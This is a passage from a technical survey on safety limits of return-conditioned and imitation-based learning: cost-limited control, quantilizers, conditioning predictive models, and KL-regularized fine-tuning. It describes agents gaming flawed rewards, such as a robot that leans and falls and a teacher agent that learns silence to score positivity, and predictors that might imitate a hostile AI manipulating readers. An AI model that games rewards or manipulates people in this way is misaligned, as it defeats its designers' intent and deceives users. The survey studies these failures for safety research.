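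The bound on the bias is loose. Even with a perfect network and exact rewards and costs, it is at least $2H^2\epsilon$, where $H$ is the number of steps in a run and $\epsilon$ is the chance of an unexpected next state at each step. For a 200-step run with $\epsilon = 0.001$, that is 80, or four times a cost limit of 20. The theorem gives a reason to expect a smooth relation between command and result, which a Gaussian process can learn from measurements, but the bound is too loose to show that a model will do what the user commanded.

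A second theorem gives the safety guarantee. If the starting commands are safe and the Gaussian process describes the achieved cost correctly, then with probability at least $1 - \Delta$, where the user chooses $\Delta$, every command PLS tries has an average cost within the limit. The proof also assumes a known constant $L$, the most the cost can change per unit of distance between two commands. Wachi and colleagues set $L$ to 0 in their experiments, following earlier work. Taken literally, their rule would then accept every command once one passed, so the program presumably checks each candidate's own upper bound on cost. The guarantee would still hold with that change, but it would depend entirely on the Gaussian process being correct, and they set its parameters by hand.

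### Test results

They tested PLS on nine simulated robot tasks with cost limits of 20 and 40. The table shows the number of tasks on which each method's average cost exceeded the limit. Returns are scaled so that 1 equals the best recorded return.

| Method | Over the limit of 20 | Over the limit of 40 | Average return, limit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLS | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0.74 |
| CDT | 2 | 1 | 0.72 |
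| CPQ | 1 | 2 | 0.00 |
| CCAC | 5 | 4 | 0.56 |
| COptiDICE | 5 | 4 | 0.45 |
| BEAR-Lag | 6 | 7 | 0.38 |
| BCQ-Lag | 8 | 8 | 0.78 |

The last five methods are offline learners that build the cost limit into training. CPQ rarely broke the limit but earned almost no reward, because it treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe.

The comparison between PLS and CDT is the most informative because both use the same kind of model and differ only in the commands. The researchers commanded CDT to achieve the best recorded return at a cost equal to the limit. With a limit of 20, a simulated ant running in circles incurred 2.23 times the permitted cost under CDT and returned 0.47. Under PLS, it incurred 0.77 times the permitted cost and returned 0.41. On Hopper, CDT used only 12% of its cost limit and returned 0.68, while PLS used 42% and returned 0.83. However, PLS had an advantage because it could try commands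 in the test environment, while the other methods learned only from recorded data.

PLS did not exceed the best recorded return on any task. Its highest score was 1.00, on HalfCheetah. BCQ-Lag scored 1.03 and 1.04 on that task under the two limits, but incurred 27 and 14 times the permitted cost.

Wachi and colleagues report that PLS tried some unsafe commands during the search, but that most were safe and it recovered quickly after a violation. They attribute the remaining risk to the probabilistic nature of the guarantee and the difficulty of building an accurate Gaussian process. PLS gives users a small, readable control that they can calibrate with few trials, but its safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of the Gaussian process.

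### Harms outside the certificate

The limit applies to the average cost across runs. A policy with a cost of 0 in nine runs out of ten and 180 in the tenth averages 18, which satisfies a limit of 20. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead requires the average cost to be exactly zero. Since costs can't be negative, this rules out violations in practically every run.

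The cost signal also has to include every harm that matters. In the running tasks, a robot that stayed between the boundaries and under the speed limit would have a cost of zero even if it hit a bystander. PLS would certify that behavior because it measures the same signal. The countdown also needs accurate feedback. If a sensor misses half the violations, a robot with a budget of 10 will have committed about 20 by the time its command reaches zero.

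Luck can make a strict command unsafe. Suppose a shortcut always earns 10 points, with a cost of 0 half the time and 40 the other half, while a detour always earns 6 points at a cost of 0. Only lucky runs through the shortcut match a command to earn 10 at a cost of 0, so by Bayes' rule the model takes the shortcut every time, at an average cost of 20. PLS would measure this cost if it tried the command. But it might first predict a low cost, because its Gaussian process assumes that similar commands have similar results, and here the cost jumps.

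Cost commands lower than any in the data are also a risk. The CDT results that showed a safe response to unseen cost limits covered only higher limits. PLS offers some protection because it starts from commands known to be safe and expands from there, but its first theorem does not cover commands that the data never match.

An RCSL model also gives no warning when the data cannot support a command. By contrast, *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) describes a procedure for choosing which recorded runs to imitate that certifies its selection where it can, and otherwise returns a conservative selection explicitly marked as uncertified.

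## Whether a ceiling set by the data makes a system safe

A cost limit protects only against harms that someone has listed and can measure. A model that could never outdo its training data might offer broader protection. If it does only what people have already done, it should not find a new dangerous strategy. Some researchers have proved theorems based on this idea, and others have found ways it can fail.

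### The safety case for imitation

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an imitator and proved that events that are very unlikely when the demonstrator acts stay unlikely when the imitator acts. Earlier theory assumed that a task restarts after each attempt, but their proof covers a single run with no resets, in which a mistake may be permanent.

The imitator begins with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it watches. At each step it does the following:

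1. It keeps the models whose weight is large enough, according to a threshold $\alpha$.
2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models gives.
3. It acts with those probabilities. Where the models disagree, they add up to less than one, and with the leftover probability it asks the demonstrator to choose.

If the remaining models give some action a probability between 11% and 44%, the imitator takes it 11% of the time. As long as the true demonstrator is among those models, the imitator never takes an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would.

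In a toy test, the imitator chose restaurants for a travel agency's clients, who quit if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. It had about half a million candidate models. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,000 of which needed a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

The general theorem gives a much weaker guarantee when actual numbers are used. With two actions, 1,000 steps, a prior weight of 1% on the true demonstrator and a threshold of 0.001, it gives a useful limit only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability below about 1 in $10^{730{,}000}$. The theorem also assumes that the true demonstrator is on the list, which Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many realistic settings. It doesn't cover an RCSL model, which keeps no such list and never asks for help.

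### Quantilizers

A perfect imitator is only as good as the average of its data. Jessica Taylor proposed a compromise called a *quantilizer*, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions $D$, such as what people usually do. It ranks the actions by expected payoff and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. Discarding the rest multiplies the probability of any remaining action by at most $1/q$:

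$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Suppose one in 10,000 recorded trading plans crashes the market, costing other people \$1 million, and is also the most profitable plan.

| Policy | Chance of the crash | Average cost to others |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate all plans | 1 in 10,000 | \$100 |
| Pick from the top 10% | 1 in 1,000 | \$1,000 |
| Pick from the top 1% | 1 in 100 | \$10,000 |
| Always pick the most profitable plan | Certain | \$1,000,000 |

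The bound holds for every harm, including ones nobody has thought of, because it depends only on how often people already do the harmful thing. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm has a higher expected payoff.

Percentile behavior cloning is a quantilizer that treats each whole run as one action. RCSL has the same bound in a deterministic world, where commanding a return found in the data reproduces the recorded runs that earned it. If one run in ten earned that return, no run becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the data, so return coverage plays the role of $q$. The safety guarantee therefore weakens as the commanded return rises and fewer runs earn it.

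The bound also weakens if selection happens at every step. With $\delta = 0.1$, for example, Ding and colleagues' rule can make an action ten times as likely in each state, so a harm that takes five unusual actions in a row could become 100,000 times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to multi-step tasks and gives an efficient algorithm for computing the policy.

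*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three games with a flawed reward. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the designer wanted it to travel. Agents trained to maximize the flawed reward exploited it in all three games, and the robot leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers trained on human play outperformed these agents in all three by the designer's measure. The strictest quantilizer did much better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Of those two, the theory gives a guarantee only for the pinball game. The experiments therefore support staying near human behavior more clearly than they support selecting the best of it.

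### Harm without a high return

A ceiling on return doesn't rule out harmful actions, because an action can be harmful without earning a high return. Harmful actions may also be more common in the best recorded runs. Suppose the salesperson lied in ten of 1,000 recorded sales calls, and those ten were among the 20 most profitable. A model that imitates all the calls would lie in 1% of its own, but a model told to match the profits of the top 20 would lie in half, even though it does nothing that isn't in the data.

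Selecting for high returns can also filter out good behavior that the reward doesn't measure. If some factory workers stopped the line to fix a gas leak, their shifts would show lower output, and a model told to match the highest-output shifts would keep the line running during a leak. *When to use quantilization* requires that a quantilizer not make rare, very valuable actions less frequent. If unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

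Actions that are harmless in separate runs can also be dangerous together, such as opening a gas valve and lighting a burner. A model that does both has stitched the runs together, even if the result earns a lower return than either run.

One can test this argument by measuring harm at each commanded return. Liu, Guo and colleagues did this and found that raising the command pushed only the model trained without relabeled runs over the cost limit. So high commands can lead to harm, but training can weaken that link for a harm the designers measure.

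A limit on each run also doesn't limit the number of runs. *When to use quantilization* describes imitation as theoretically safe but says it could basically produce only an AI that is faster than people, not one that thinks better. Even that would be a large change, because a model that copied one competent fraudster could run as thousands of copies at once.

### Networks that leave the data

The proof of the ceiling assumes a perfectly trained model and a command found in the data. The quantilizer bound assumes that the model never takes an action missing from the data. Carey proved that a strategy that gives any probability to an action missing from the demonstrations can perform arbitrarily badly in the worst case. In a continuous action space, such as the forces at a robot's joints, no method that outputs one fixed action in each state therefore has a worst-case guarantee.

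A network can behave in ways that never appear in its training data without becoming more capable. If half the recorded drivers pass a tree on the left and half on the right, a network that outputs the average action drives into the tree. No driver did this, and the return is far below the ceiling. The Constrained Decision Transformer likewise incurred far higher costs (penalties for unsafe behavior) when it output a single predicted action instead of a probability distribution over actions.

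Whether networks also exceed the ceiling in return is a separate question. The best test so far is to remove the highest-return runs, as Pei and colleagues did, and then command the returns those runs earned. Repeating this with larger and larger networks would show whether the limit comes from the method or from the weakness of small networks. If larger networks beat the best remaining run by growing margins, the ceiling would be a temporary safeguard at best. The evidence on whether size helps with stitching is mixed.

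### The incentive to remove the ceiling

Even a firm ceiling would protect only until someone removed it. Zhou and colleagues beat the best recorded return by training on imagined runs, and other groups did so using learned values. Some additions, such as the search that strengthened the chess model Allie, need no retraining, so a developer who releases a model trained only by imitation can't prevent its users from making it stronger.

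The case for removing the ceiling is that human data limit progress. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities but probably can't produce superhuman ability across many important subjects, because new theorems and technologies are not in the data. Its main example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof-checking program.

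"Welcome to the Era of Experience", by David Silver and Richard Sutton, argues that systems that learn from human ratings have a similar ceiling, because an agent can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. The paper proposes rewards based on measured consequences, such as exam results for a tutoring program or a user's resting heart rate for a health assistant. User feedback would adjust how the system combines these measurements.

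Silver and Sutton accept that this has safety costs. Agents that pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to intervene, and systems that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. These concessions support part of the safety case for imitation. They also list three safety benefits:

- An agent that keeps learning can notice that its behavior is upsetting people and change it.
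- People can correct a bad reward function step by step before it does great damage.
- Physical experiments take time, which may slow an AI system's improvement of itself.

The first two benefits depend on people noticing the problem in time and on the agent accepting the correction. The third doesn't apply to work that a computer can check, as AlphaProof's millions of proofs show.

*"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to Silver and Sutton's essay, agrees that future AI will have more in common with MuZero, a 2019 system that learned to play games by reinforcement, than with language models. It strongly disputes that researchers already know, even in outline, how to make such systems follow commands or care about people. In the discussion of the post, its writer expects ordinary debugging to fix the dishonesty of reasoning models such as OpenAI's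 o3, but worries about later systems in which reinforcement learning has a much more central role. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) accepts the general direction of the essay, on the grounds that static datasets describe the past.

Investors are also backing this direction. Silver has left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about one billion dollars in its first funding round, according to *Era of Experience* (2026). Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes Oak Lab, which Sutton cofounded to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience rather than from people.

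This incentive is stronger when the ceiling limits performance more. If imitation did about as well as learning from experience for the same money, few users would bother to remove the ceiling. Removing it can also be difficult, since dynamic programming often fails on long tasks. But the large gains from search and self-generated data in chess and mathematics suggest that users will often find it worthwhile.

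### Data from sources other than people

The best recorded return is a human limit only if people produced the records. Trained agents produced D4RL's locomotion data, and a chess database may include games in which a player secretly copied a computer's moves. Suppose players cheat this way in one game in 1,000 and always reach a very high standard, which honest players reach in one game in 10,000. By Bayes' rule, about 91% of the games at that standard involve cheating, so a model commanded to play that well would mostly imitate a chess engine.

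Text has the same problem. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) gave a version of GPT-3.5 the heading "The future of AI", and it wrote an article that ended by stating that an AI had written it. They take this as a sign that the model had seen enough AI-written text to expect more. It is weak evidence, because the model had also been fine-tuned, which may have taught it to describe itself as an AI. They could not reproduce the output later. Their broader point, that future training data will contain more AI text as more of it appears online, doesn't depend on this example.

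Developers could use only old data or filter out AI-written text. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that filtering is enough. If a little AI text gets through, training no longer pushes the model to learn that every author is human. An AI system could also influence what people write.

This argument is easier to check than the others because someone can audit where the data came from. The human ceiling remains meaningful when a dataset has a verified limit on the skill of its sources, as with chess games of players rated below 1000. Nobody has verified such a limit for a large collection of internet text.

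### Asking for work that no person could do

A model might imitate an AI even if its data contain no AI output. Hubinger and colleagues treat an advanced language model as a predictor that infers what kind of world would produce the text it has been given. For example, an exceptionally strong chess game most likely came from a great human player in 1990 but from a computer in 2022. Similarly, a request for a brilliant piece of research may lead the model to predict what an AI would write. If the model assigns a high probability to that AI being hostile, it may imitate a hostile AI trying to manipulate the reader.

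The danger grows as the request becomes less likely. Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in a million to a hidden, hostile AI that could produce any document. The next table shows the probability the model should then assign to that AI having written the requested document.

| Chance that people would produce the document | Probability that the AI wrote it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
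| 1 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

A predictor can be dangerous without being superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries to do exactly what a hostile superintelligence would do. Trusting that person's advice would be unwise, and hundreds of such people could be a serious threat.

They suggest several limits on what to ask:

- *Ask for no more than the model can do.* A user can try a series of less and less likely requests, measure the quality of the results, and stop when quality stops improving. Going further adds risk without any benefit.
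- *Stay within what people could achieve.* They think careful requests might safely reach the level of the best conceivable person or group, but nothing beyond that.
- *Ask for small pieces of work separately.* Feeding one answer into the next request makes the combined result less and less likely to have come from people.
- *Describe a world with less AI.* The request could include an event that slows AI development, such as a disaster that destroys chip factories.

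The last option is limited because the model may assign some probability to a powerful AI already existing and having faked the evidence. Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledge that predicting the future is safe when hostile AI is unlikely in that future, which is when people least need the method, and dangerous when it is likely.

Their first limit has a direct counterpart in return conditioning, where a user can raise the commanded return until the achieved return levels off, and stop there. The Decision Transformer's performance often levels off. But the argument about hostile authors applies only to a model that represents who produced its data, and a small network trained on a walking robot probably doesn't. A chess model is a better candidate, since researchers have found that one such model internally estimates the players' skill.

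That finding suggests an experiment. Researchers could train a language model on text by people and by AI systems, labeled for quality but not authorship, and then request higher and higher quality. If a classifier applied to the network's internal states increasingly detected an AI author, this would support the argument, especially if it happened before quality stopped improving. If the model kept writing like its best human authors, that would count against the argument.

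### A weak anchor in unfamiliar situations

Many developers train a language model to predict human text, then improve it with reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The original model, called the *base policy*, is meant to keep the result close to human behavior. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a model trained to imitate humans can't reliably do this.

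The penalty uses the *KL divergence*, which measures how much evidence an observer gets, on average, that the new policy is acting instead of the base policy. A policy that picks from the top fraction $q$ of the base policy's behavior has a KL divergence of $\ln(1/q)$ nats, the natural-log unit. Picking from the top 1% gives 4.6 nats, and 10 nats corresponds to selecting one case in about 22,000.

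A policy can be close to an imitator without being close to the person imitated. Suppose a worker never opens a particular valve, and an excellent imitator opens it once in 1,000 times because it is uncertain. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the worker, because the policy sometimes does something the worker never does.

The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable model of the demonstrator and gives shorter programs more weight. The proof has four steps:

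1. Take any model that fits the demonstrator's past behavior, and choose a simple event that has never happened.
2. Make a second model that acts the same way until that event occurs and then pursues the highest possible reward.
3. Both models fit the past equally well, so no amount of data from before the event can favor one over the other. The second program is only slightly longer, so it keeps a sizable share of the weight.
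4. When the event occurs, a reward-seeking policy can follow the second model at a small, one-time cost in KL divergence.

If the extra instructions took 30 bits, the total KL divergence would be at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats, however long the policy kept acting. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this number falls extremely slowly. The bound would be the same even if the demonstrators had never done anything dangerous.

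The experiment used the language model Mixtral both as the base policy and to write a student's lines in a conversation. An agent was trained to play the teacher and rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. Each conversation had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats. The 20-nat agent learned to say nothing, which often led the student to say nothing too. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the nats it used came in the first few turns, because the base policy then predicted that the silence would continue.

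The 10-nat agent did the same with moderate success. Teachers probably answer worried students with repeated silence in fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations, so the agent had probably moved much further from human behavior than from the model of that behavior. GPT-3.5 compared the resulting conversations and usually preferred the base model's.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
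|---|---|---|
| Base model against the 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against the 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |

Lengthening the conversations without changing the total budget didn't make silence less common, and with a budget of 20 nats, silence became more common. The limit per word was stricter, but the agent had to use budget on the switch only once.

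The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was easy to reach because it is simple, but the experiment didn't show that the highest-reward policies are generally simple. The base model was also not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and the results include only six trained agents. A stronger test would train agents at a fixed budget from base models given increasing amounts of human data, and measure how often the agents do things that people never do. The theorem predicts that this rate would fall only slightly, so a steep fall would suggest that real networks are better anchors than the ideal imitator.

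RCSL has no reinforcement learning step, but a command can exploit the same errors. If the network gives a small probability to a kind of run that isn't in the training data, commanding a return that only such runs would earn can make them likely. Search can also make them more likely, because picking the best of 50 samples makes any one output up to 50 times as likely.

Cohen and colleagues propose using the cautious imitator from 2021 as the base policy instead. It never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, provided that the true demonstrator is among the models it keeps. An agent that stays close to this imitator therefore stays at least as close to the demonstrator. The agent would have to ask for help when the models disagreed, and nobody knows how to build a practical version for a large language model. They also concede that any rule strict enough to prevent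 radically inhuman behavior could limit how far a system can surpass people.
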